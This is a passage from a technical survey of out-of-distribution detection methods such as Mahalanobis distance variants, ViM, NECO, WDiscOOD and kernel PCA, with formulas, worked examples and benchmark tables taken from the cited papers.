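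Ren and colleagues also repeated Kamoi and Kobayashi's subset test on this pair. When they kept only the highest-variance directions, the AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 directions and fell as they added more. When they kept only the low-variance directions, the AUROC fell as they removed more of the leading ones. The distance from the overall mean, which had matched the class-wise distance on SVHN, had an AUROC of only 52.9%, close to chance. Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding thus holds for SVHN but not for images that share the style of the training set. Such images seem to differ from the training classes mainly in the features that also distinguish those classes from one another.

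The relative distance does not always help. A vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers) trained first on a large dataset and then on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 94.4% with the ordinary distance and 93.1% with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that such training leaves fewer features unrelated to the classes, so the relative distance has less to cancel. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance for each test input. With a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC over four near-OOD comparisons from 68.8% to 79.8%.

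### When small eigenvalues are badly estimated

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides by the estimated variance along each direction, so errors in small variances can change it a lot. Suppose the true variance along some direction is 0.01 but the estimate from the training sample is 0.001. That direction will then add 10 on average to the squared distance of new ID inputs instead of 1, and the detector will treat ordinary variation as a sign of an OOD input. The same error of 0.009 in an eigenvalue of 4 would make no noticeable difference. Small samples make this worse because PCA picks out the directions in which the sample varies least, so the smallest eigenvalues tend to be too small. With $N$ examples, at most $N - 1$ eigenvalues can be above zero.

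Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect of estimating the covariance from few examples when a chatbot must detect requests outside its domain. They trained the language model RoBERTa, which produces 768 features, on only five example sentences per kind of request. With a covariance matrix computed from those 60 sentences, the AUROC was 85.0%. When they recomputed the matrix from about 30,000 sentences, using the same network, the AUROC rose to 98.9%, so most of the errors came from the poor covariance estimate rather than the features. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, which are too few for a covariance matrix of 768 features to have an inverse. An exact inverse is therefore not essential, as long as the sample covers the directions in which the features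 actually vary.

One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\, \Sigma + \alpha\, \bar\lambda\, I, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j.$$

The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue moves part of the way towards the average $\bar\lambda$. No eigenvalue can fall below $\alpha \bar\lambda$, so no direction gets an enormous weight. Talur and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$. Rippel and colleagues instead use a method by Ledoit and Wolf, which estimates the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. The table shows AUROC in percent on several datasets of requests, with the energy score for comparison.

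| Dataset | Sentences used for the covariance | No correction | Shrinkage | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.39 | 94.94 | 93.43 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63 | 90.23 | 88.92 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.13 | 94.39 | 93.92 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.84 | 94.95 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 96.05 | 95.99 |

Shrinkage improved results by more than 23 points with 15 sentences but did not help with 1,500. Setting all off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix to zero worked almost as well in the smallest samples, so the exact form of the correction seems to matter less than avoiding extreme weights. The corrected distance beat the energy score, which doesn't require a covariance matrix, by at most 1.5 points.

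Shrinkage also weakens any real signal in the low-variance directions. In the three-feature example, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the variances from 4, 1 and 0.01 to 3.77, 1.07 and 0.18. B still stands out, with a squared distance of 26.5, but A's squared distance falls from 25 to 1.4, below the 2.1 of C, which is an ordinary input. If the small variance was well estimated, shrinkage has made detection worse in this example.

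Truncation removes the low-variance directions and sums $t_j^2 / \lambda_j$ over only the first $k$. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) apply it to the class-wise distance in *ReMaD*. They keep enough directions to cover 99% of the within-class variance, or 95% if the variance falls off slowly, meaning that the eigenvalue at the 95% mark is still more than 1% of the largest. They tested it without further training on three CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, truncation raised the average AUROC across the three models from 69.5% to 71.8% on near-OOD sets and from 81.9% to 87.9% on far-OOD sets.

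Estimation error is unlikely to explain this gain, since the models have at most 768 features and ImageNet-1K supplies 1.28 million examples. Bolluyt and Comaniciu argue that a general-purpose model has many features that a given dataset barely uses, and that dividing by their tiny variances magnifies noise. On CIFAR-10, the same truncation changed the AUROC by less than one point. Low-variance directions helped detect images of house numbers with a CIFAR-10 classifier, but in CLIP-type models they made even far-OOD images harder to detect.

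### Mahalanobis++

Like the reconstruction error, the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to the length of feature vectors. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet networks with similar accuracy. A SwinV2 classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly and had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, the hand-checked OOD set. A vision transformer was less accurate, at 84.5%, but had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

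If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly constant, because the squared length is a sum of many separate contributions whose variations largely average out. In the SwinV2, lengths varied far more than a Gaussian would allow, both within and between classes. A covariance shared by all classes can't fit such data well, because it is too narrow for classes with long feature vectors and too wide for those with short ones. Long vectors got high anomaly scores and short ones got low scores, whether they were ID or OOD. In the transformer that did well, the lengths were roughly as expected under the Gaussian model.

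Mahalanobis++ replaces $z$ by $z / \lVert z \rVert$ before computing the class means, the shared covariance and the distance. For the SwinV2, this cut the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD sets, and the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone, it fell by an average of 10.9 points. Scaling the features helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

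Scaling also fixed a failure on images of a single colour or of simple noise. These should be easy to reject, but they often produce short feature vectors, which the unscaled distance accepts. Before scaling, the SwinV2 had an FPR95 of 10% or more on ten of 17 such kinds of synthetic image, and after scaling it had none that high.

Mahalanobis++ did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on only three of the 44 networks. These were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with "augreg", a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on one transformer and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the other. The lengths of the transformers' features already needed little correction, and scaling them may have discarded useful information.

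### Why the distance works for some networks and fails for others

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for properties of the training features that predict how well the distance will work. They compared 22 transformer networks, or backbones, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset and the same five OOD sets as Müller and Hein. The backbones came from several families and differed in size, pretraining data, and whether they had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The average FPR95 of the class-wise distance ranged from 25% to 57%, and classification accuracy predicted it poorly.

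To find where the signal lies, they measured the separation along each eigenvector of $\Sigma_w$, with $t_j$ now measured from the nearest class mean:

$$\text{sep}_j = \frac{1}{\lambda_j} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[t_j^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[t_j^2\big] \right).$$

They also recomputed FPR95 using only the first $K$ directions, and then only the last $K$. Some backbones came close to their best result with a few leading directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. For a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more classes, the low-variance directions gave the best FPR95. The earlier studies therefore disagree because networks differ, as well as because near-OOD and far-OOD inputs differ.

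Their most important finding is that a large separation along a direction need not lower FPR95. A BEiTv2 network fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K showed stronger separation along many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but it was no better at detecting OOD inputs. On NINCO, the ImageNet-1K network had an FPR95 of 50.6%, compared with 47.5% for the ImageNet-21K network.

This is possible because $\text{sep}_j$ compares averages, while FPR95 depends on how many OOD inputs fall below a threshold. Suppose ten of 100 OOD inputs have very large scores and the other 90 score like ID inputs. The average separation is large, but a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 86 of the 100 OOD inputs. A wide spread in the ID scores also raises FPR95, because it pushes the threshold up. Janiak and colleagues trace part of that spread to the direction of the deviation. If the variances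 along two axes are 4 and 0.01, a deviation of length one has a squared distance of 0.25 along the first axis and 100 along the second. ID inputs that are equally far from their class mean can therefore get very different scores.

Their predictor combines two numbers computed from ID features alone. The first is the local intrinsic dimension $m_{\text{loc}}$, which estimates how many directions the data fill in a small neighbourhood. If $r_j$ is the distance from a feature vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

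$$m_{\text{loc}} = -\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_j}{r_k} \right)^{-1},$$

averaged over the dataset, with $k = 50$. The second is the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to $\log \lambda_j$ against $j$, for the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_w$. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variation within classes. Across backbones, a lower product $m_{\text{loc}} |s|$ went with a lower FPR95.

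Janiak and colleagues then used this product to decide how strongly to scale the features. They replace $z$ by

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^\beta},$$

which keeps the direction and changes the length to $\lVert z \rVert^{1 - \beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of lengths 100 and 4 end up with lengths 10 and 2, so the difference shrinks but does not vanish. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates it. For each $\beta$ on a grid from −2 to 2, they recompute the product, and they select the value inside the range at which it differs most from the average of its two end values.

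That rule fits awkwardly with the predictor because a low product predicts good detection across backbones, yet the rule tends to pick the $\beta$ with the highest product. Within one backbone, the product usually rises and then falls as $\beta$ grows. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not hold within one. They link the product to the spread of the ID scores through a related formula with three fitted coefficients. The formula's rank correlation with that spread had a median of only 0.54 and varied widely between backbones, so the rule is better judged by its results.

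The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD sets. "21K→1K" means training on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K, "L" marks a larger network, and "chosen β" is the value the rule selects.

| Backbone | Class-wise, β = 0 | Class-wise, β = 1 | Class-wise, chosen β | Relative, β = 0 | Relative, β = 1 | Relative, chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2, 1K | 40.2 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 37.1 |
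| ViT, 1K | 45.7 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| ViT, 21K→1K | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| ViT-L, 21K→1K | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| DeiT3, 1K | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 40.8 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| DeiT3, 21K→1K | 37.6 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 35.1 | 34.5 |
| DeiT3-L, 22K→1K | 36.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 35.5 |
| EVA02, 1K | 37.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
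| EVA02, 21K→1K | 40.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| CLIP, 1K | 40.2 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| CLIP, 12K→1K | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| CLIP-L, 12K→1K | 29.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| Average | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

For the class-wise distance, the chosen $\beta$ beat both fixed values on seven of the twelve backbones and averaged 0.7 points better than Mahalanobis++. Most of that advantage comes from two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Both used the augreg recipe, for which Müller and Hein also found that scaling to unit length hurts performance. With the chosen $\beta$, the distance worked as well or almost as well on these two models as it did without scaling. On most other backbones, the chosen $\beta$ was less than a point better than scaling to unit length, and on EVA02 (21K→1K) it was 1.3 points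 worse.

On NINCO, the choice between the class-wise and the relative distance affected the average FPR95 over a wider set of 21 backbones more than the choice of $\beta$ did. The class-wise distance averaged 46.5% without scaling, 45.0% with scaling to unit length and 44.5% with the chosen $\beta$. The relative distance averaged 42.8% without scaling and 41.8% with the chosen $\beta$.

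## Combining the residual with the classifier's output

The residual contains no information about which class an input resembles or how strongly. The logits contain this information but leave out much of the feature vector. An OOD input can therefore look normal by one measure but not the other.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that whether the residual or the energy score works better depends on the dataset. With BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, the length of the residual had an AUROC of 97.7% on Textures, compared with 81.1% for the energy score. On iNaturalist, the residual had 76.8% and the energy score 84.5%. The plants in iNaturalist differ from the training classes in fine details, which the residual may miss because it ignores classes.

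### ViM: the residual as an extra class

ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", converts the residual into the logit of an additional, imaginary class. It starts by moving the origin of the feature space to a point $o$ chosen so that the last layer no longer needs its bias:

$$o = -W^{+} b, \qquad W(z - o) = Wz + W W^{+} b = Wz + b.$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for every matrix. The last equality requires that $b$ equal $W$ times some vector. That is normally true for BiT, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. With the 768 features of a typical vision transformer, $W W^{+} b$ is only the closest such product to $b$, so the bias vanishes only approximately. The approximation affects the point from which ViM measures the residual but not the logits, which still come from the original layer.

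The shifted training features form the rows of a matrix $X$, and ViM keeps the $q$ eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ with the largest eigenvalues. Unlike ordinary PCA, this does not subtract the mean. If the columns of $R$ are the discarded eigenvectors, the residual has length $\lVert R^\top (z - o) \rVert$, and the virtual logit is

$$\ell_0 = \alpha \left\lVert R^\top (z - o) \right\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c \ell_c(x_i)}{\sum_i \left\lVert R^\top (z_i - o) \right\rVert},$$

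where the sums run over training images. The factor $\alpha$ makes the average virtual logit equal to the average top logit. Without it, the softmax might drown out the residual or let it dominate, because exponentials magnify any difference in scale. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0} + \sum_c e^{\ell_c}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes has an average top logit of 8 and an average residual length of 4 on its training data, so $\alpha = 2$. A new input has the logits 8, 2 and 1, whose exponentials add up to about 2,991. If its residual has length 4.5, the virtual logit is 9 and the score is $8103 / (8103 + 2991) = 0.73$. If the residual has length 2, the virtual logit is 4 and the score is $55 / (55 + 2991) = 0.02$. A confident classification can outweigh a long residual. If the top logit were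 12 instead of 8, a virtual logit of 9 would give a score of only 0.05.

The score is not the probability that the input is OOD. In this example, a typical ID input with the average residual length and the average top logit scores about 0.5.

ViM is in fact the energy score plus a scaled residual. Dividing $S_{\text{ViM}}$ by $1 - S_{\text{ViM}}$ and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{S_{\text{ViM}}}{1 - S_{\text{ViM}}} = \ell_0 - \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c} = \alpha \left\lVert R^\top (z - o) \right\rVert + S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

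The left side rises whenever $S_{\text{ViM}}$ rises, so both expressions rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

Wang and colleagues compared the sum with its two parts on BiT, keeping 1,000 directions. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent.

| OOD set | Residual alone | Energy alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 67.85 / 80.58 | 73.42 / 84.77 | 43.96 / 91.54 |
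| Textures | 11.16 / 97.66 | 73.91 / 81.09 | 4.69 / 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 80.41 / 76.76 | 74.98 / 84.47 | 55.71 / 89.30 |
| ImageNet-O | 65.50 / 81.57 | 96.40 / 63.59 | 61.50 / 83.87 |
| Average | 56.23 / 84.14 | 79.68 / 78.48 | 41.46 / 90.91 |

ViM beat both the residual and energy on all four sets. Combining them helped less with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where the average FPR95 was 30.2% for the residual, 22.4% for energy and 18.1% for ViM. ViM had the highest average AUROC on each of six networks, but on three of them it led the Mahalanobis distance by less than one point.

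ViM did less well in later tests. Guan and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 61.8% for ViM on a ResNet-50, slightly worse than the 58.4% of the energy score. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, examined 296 vision transformers. With ViM, some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an FPR95 below 40% on NINCO. But on models pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, detectors that use the features directly, including ViM, often had an FPR95 above 90%, and the logits alone worked better. Since ViM contains the energy score, the residual must have made the results worse there. The factor $\alpha$ equalises the sizes of the two parts regardless of which is informative.

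### Dividing by the feature length and multiplying

Guan and colleagues combine the two sources differently. To offset the greater length of ID features, they divide the reconstruction error $e(x)$ by the length of the feature vector:

$$r(x) = \frac{e(x)}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

On its own, $r(x)$ still separates ID from OOD inputs only weakly. They therefore use it to scale down another score. With the energy score as partner, the anomaly score is

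$$S(x) = -\bigl(1 - r(x)\bigr) \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

For the logits 8, 2 and 1, the logarithm is 8.0. An $r$ of 0.2 gives an anomaly score of −6.4, and an $r$ of 0.5 gives −4.0, which is more anomalous.

Multiplying requires no coefficient like $\alpha$, but the balance between the two factors then depends on the level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the ranking by energy alone unchanged but can change the ranking by the product, because the same difference in $r$ multiplies a larger number. If the logarithm were negative, a larger $r$ would make an input look more normal.

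In their experiments, the residual worked best when combined with ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before the last layer and then computes the energy score. The table gives FPR95 in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, before and after multiplying by $1 - r$.

| OOD set | Energy | Energy with $1 - r$ | ReAct | ReAct with $1 - r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 50.36 | 20.38 | 10.17 |
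| SUN | 59.26 | 54.19 | 24.20 | 18.50 |
| Places | 64.92 | 64.13 | 33.85 | 27.31 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 29.33 | 47.30 | 18.67 |
| Average | 58.41 | 49.50 | 31.43 | 18.66 |

The average AUROC rose from 86.2% to 88.8% with energy and from 93.0% to 95.8% with ReAct. The best FPR95, 18.66%, came from combining ReAct with the factor $1 - r$, but most of the improvement came from ReAct's clipping. Clipping alone lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%, about two thirds of the total improvement, and ReAct without the residual was far better than energy with it. More than half of the FPR95 reduction from $1 - r$ came from Textures, with both energy and ReAct. On the other three sets, the factor lowered FPR95 by an average of 3.7 points with energy and 7.5 with ReAct.

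Results on small images were mixed. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the factor cut the FPR95 of the energy score from 68.1% to 57.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the FPR95 from 24.7% to 25.2% with energy and from 25.9% to 27.5% with ReAct, although AUROC improved.

The classifier's score can also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 50.1%, about chance, for the energy score on SUN with an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. Guan and colleagues got 85.9% with the same architecture and training set. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used differently trained weights. ViM still reached 81.4% on the network Chen, Lin and colleagues used, so adding a residual can improve detection when the logits are poor, although it can worsen detection when they are good. Fang and colleagues later replaced the linear error in the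 product with one from kernel PCA.

### Neural collapse and NECO

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, base their score on the part of the feature vector inside the principal subspace. Their starting point is neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 in classifiers that continue training after they make no more errors on the training set. Four things happen as the loss approaches zero:

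- The features of each class gather at their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, spread as far apart as possible.
- The weight vector of each class in the last layer lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier increasingly picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the means would form an equilateral triangle in a plane. In general, $C$ class means in this arrangement span $C - 1$ dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C - 1)$. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the ID features of a fully collapsed classifier would all lie in nine dimensions around the overall mean.

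Ben Ammar and colleagues add a fifth property, that the mean of the OOD features becomes perpendicular to every ID class mean. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, saved the networks at intervals, and computed the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean features of CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This cosine settled at low values for both networks, with lower values for the transformer.

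If this holds, the principal subspace should contain most of an ID feature vector and little of an OOD one. NECO computes the share of the length that lies inside:

$$N(x) = \frac{\lVert U_q^\top z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

A high $N$ indicates an ID input, so the anomaly score is $-N$. An earlier score, NuSA, uses the same ratio but replaces the principal subspace with the space spanned by the last layer's weight vectors.

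The theorem by Ben Ammar and colleagues provides less theoretical support than it appears to. Its proof uses a lemma that projecting two perpendicular vectors onto a principal subspace leaves them perpendicular. This is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to 1 on the first axis. The theorem's main conclusion holds without the lemma, because if the class means span the subspace and the OOD mean is perpendicular to all of them, the OOD mean projects to zero. But individual OOD vectors can scatter widely in opposite directions inside the subspace and still average to zero, and Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover single inputs.

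#### How the ratio relates to the residual

NECO looks like the opposite of a residual score, but without centring it contains the same information. The kept and discarded directions together make up the whole space, so

$$\lVert U_q^\top z \rVert^2 + \lVert U_p^\top z \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N(x)^2 + \left( \frac{\lVert U_p^\top z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert} \right)^2 = 1.$$

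The two ratios are the cosine and the sine of the angle between $z$ and the subspace. One falls as the other rises, so they rank all inputs identically.

The error of Guan and colleagues differs only in its numerator, which is $\lVert U_p^\top (z - \mu) \rVert$. The identity $N^2 + r^2 = 1$ then holds for every input only if $U_p^\top \mu = 0$, that is, if the training mean lies in the principal subspace. Suppose there are two features, the principal subspace is the first axis, and the mean is (0, 3). The input (4, 3) has $N = 0.8$ and $r = 0$, while (4, 0) has $N = 1$ and $r = 0.75$. NECO therefore ranks (4, 0) as more normal, while the centred error ranks (4, 3) as more normal.

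NECO's pseudo-code differs from its formula here. It applies a fitted PCA model to the features, and common implementations of PCA subtract the mean before projecting. The numerator then becomes $\lVert U_q^\top (z - \mu) \rVert$. Writing $N_\mu$ for this version of the ratio,

$$N_\mu(x)^2 + r(x)^2 = \frac{\lVert z - \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}.$$

The right side varies from input to input, so the two scores can disagree in this version as well.

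#### What the top logit adds

For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, which adds information about the classes. They also report the effect of this step on a ResNet-50. The table shows FPR95 and AUROC averaged over ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset.

| Network | Ratio alone | Largest logit alone | Product | ViM |
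|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 33.77 / 91.51 | 33.13 / 92.99 | 27.51 / 94.05 | 29.46 / 93.56 |
| SwinV2 | 62.38 / 78.31 | 67.18 / 76.75 | 59.19 / 80.56 | 69.82 / 77.29 |
| DeiT | 88.76 / 60.10 | 67.52 / 75.86 | 63.90 / 77.44 | 81.83 / 79.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.83 / 71.85 | 78.15 / 69.54 | 71.36 / 78.89 | 76.59 / 74.31 |

The product beat both of its factors on all four networks, even on DeiT, where the ratio alone was not much better than chance. But these numbers are somewhat too favourable, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the $q$ that minimised FPR95 separately for each OOD test set. For SwinV2, the values ranged from 70 on ImageNet-O to 670 on Places. They found that performance changes little once $q$ is large enough, and suggest keeping 90% of the variance in practice.

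The chosen values also fit poorly with the theory. Full collapse on CIFAR-10 would need nine directions, but the best values were 40 and 100 for the vision transformer and 130 and 250 for the ResNet-18. On ImageNet-1K, the ideal arrangement of 1,000 class means needs 999 dimensions, but the vision transformer has only 768 features. The ratio may well work for the same reason as other length-normalised residuals, whether or not the network has collapsed.

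NECO did worst when OOD images resembled the training classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO's AUROC was 88.6% on SVHN but 70.3% on CIFAR-10, where the maximum softmax probability reached 75.4%. The features of images like those in CIFAR-10 probably have large components along the class directions, which makes the images look ID under a score of this kind.

### WDiscOOD: separate distances in two subspaces

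WDiscOOD splits the feature space by how well each direction separates the classes, whereas ViM and NECO split it by variance. WDiscOOD also replaces the logits with a distance to the nearest class mean, and it needs class labels for the training data but no classification layer.

Chen and colleagues first "whiten" the features, multiplying them by $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$ so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction. They then apply linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions $w$ with a high ratio of variation between classes to variation within them:

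$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S_b w}{w^\top S_w w}.$$

The matrices $S_b$ and $S_w$ describe the scatter of the class means and the scatter within classes. After whitening, the denominator is the same for every unit vector, so the method amounts to PCA on the class means. The top directions span the discriminative subspace, and everything perpendicular to them forms the residual subspace. If $a(x)$ is the distance to the nearest class mean in the first and $b(x)$ the distance to the overall mean in the second, the anomaly score is

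$$S_{\text{WD}}(x) = a(x) + \alpha\, b(x).$$

The WDiscOOD score is closely related to the class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which becomes an ordinary distance after whitening. For a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues keep 1,000 discriminative directions, enough to hold all the differences between 1,000 class means. The class means therefore coincide in the residual subspace, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is $a^2 + b^2$. WDiscOOD uses the same two distances but weights them differently, with $\alpha = 5$ for this network.

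The results are also close. Over six OOD sets, the average FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 49.9% for WDiscOOD, 53.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 53.7% for ViM. On a vision transformer, the averages were 26.4%, 27.2% and 27.5%, respectively. Whitening mattered much more than the choice among these methods. Removing it raised the FPR95 of WDiscOOD on the ResNet-50 from 49.9% to 74.6%.

The discriminative distance worked better on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, and the residual distance worked better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. This resembles the split between energy and residual on BiT, although neither distance uses logits. On the ResNet-50, the residual distance alone had an average AUROC of 86.6%. Adding the discriminative distance raised it by only 0.7 points, to 87.2%, but lowered FPR95 by 3.9 points.

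WDiscOOD uses no logits, so it also works on image encoders without a classifier. On a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, its average FPR95 was 40.1%, compared with 42.5% for nearest neighbours. On a CLIP encoder, it was 77.6%, barely better than the 78.0% for the Mahalanobis distance.

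## Kernel PCA and its reconstruction error

The detectors described so far fit the training features with flat subspaces or with ellipsoids around a mean, and neither shape suits a curved cloud of data. Suppose the training points lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Their variance is the same in every direction, so PCA with $q = 1$ keeps an arbitrary line through the centre. A training point can have an error of up to 1, while the empty centre of the circle has an error of 0. With $q = 2$, the error is 0 everywhere. The Mahalanobis distance also fails, because it is smallest at the centre.

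A mapping to a space with more dimensions can flatten the circle. Take

$$\Phi(x) = \left( x_1^2,\; x_2^2,\; \sqrt{2}\, x_1 x_2 \right).$$

Every point on the unit circle satisfies $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so the first two coordinates of every mapped point add up to 1, and all the mapped points lie in one plane. PCA with $q = 2$ finds that plane. A point's reconstruction error is the distance from its mapped point to the plane, $|x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1| / \sqrt{2}$, which is 0 on the circle, 0.71 at its centre and 2.12 at the point (2, 0).

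### Kernels

PCA can do its work without these coordinates, because it needs only inner products, and for this mapping there is a shortcut:

$$\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(y) = (x^\top y)^2.$$

For $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (3, 1)$, the inner product is 5 and its square is 25. Applying $\Phi$ to both vectors and then taking the inner product gives the same result, $1 \cdot 9 + 4 \cdot 1 + 2\sqrt{2} \cdot 3\sqrt{2} = 25$. A kernel is a function $k(x, y)$ that equals the inner product of $x$ and $y$ after some fixed mapping. Papers usually call the space that $\Phi$ maps into the "feature space", but "kernel space" avoids confusion with the features of a network. The vector $x$ can hold raw pixels or a network's feature vector.

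*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) used this shortcut to carry out PCA in spaces with too many coordinates to compute explicitly. A 16 by 16 image has about ten billion products of five pixels, each a coordinate, yet evaluating the kernel $(x^\top y)^5$ takes little more computation than one inner product of two 256-dimensional vectors.

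Most of the detectors in this section use the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the width. Its value is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its kernel space has infinitely many dimensions. Since $k(x, x) = 1$, every mapped point has length one, so the whole dataset lies on a sphere in that space.

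### PCA from kernel values

Write $\tilde\Phi(x)$ for a mapped point after subtracting the mean of the mapped training points. A direction $v$ in kernel space is a principal component with variance $\lambda$ if

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde\Phi(x_i) \left( \tilde\Phi(x_i)^\top v \right) = \lambda v.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the centred training points. If $\lambda$ is not zero, $v$ must be such a sum too, $v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde\Phi(x_i)$. This reduces the search for a direction in a huge space to a search for $N$ weights. Taking the inner product of both sides with each training point gives $\tilde K^2 \alpha = N \lambda \tilde K \alpha$, where $\tilde K$ holds the inner products of the centred training points. It is enough to solve

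$$\tilde K \alpha = N \lambda\, \alpha,$$

because the solutions this misses differ only by weights that add up to the zero vector in kernel space.

The centring also needs only kernel values. If $K$ is the matrix with entries $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$, then

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_r K_{ir} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_r K_{rj} + \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{r,s} K_{rs}.$$

An eigenvalue routine returns weight vectors of length one, but $v$ itself must have length one. Its squared length is $\alpha^\top \tilde K \alpha = N\lambda\, \alpha^\top \alpha$, so each weight vector has to be divided by the square root of its eigenvalue $N\lambda$. The coordinate of a new input along the $l$-th component is then

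$$f_l(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^{(l)}\, \tilde k(x_i, x),$$

where $\tilde k$ applies the same centring, with averages over the training points only.

Ordinary PCA on $m$ features has at most $m$ components, but kernel PCA can have almost as many as there are training points. Schölkopf and colleagues used these additional components to classify 256-pixel images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier had an error rate of 8.6% at best on ordinary principal components and 4.0% on 2,048 kernel components.

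In a smaller experiment, they scattered points around a parabola and applied a kernel of degree 2. The third component accounted for 3.4% of the variance and seemed to capture mostly the scatter, so they suggested dropping it to reduce noise. A reconstruction error instead measures what lies along the dropped directions.

### The error without a reconstruction

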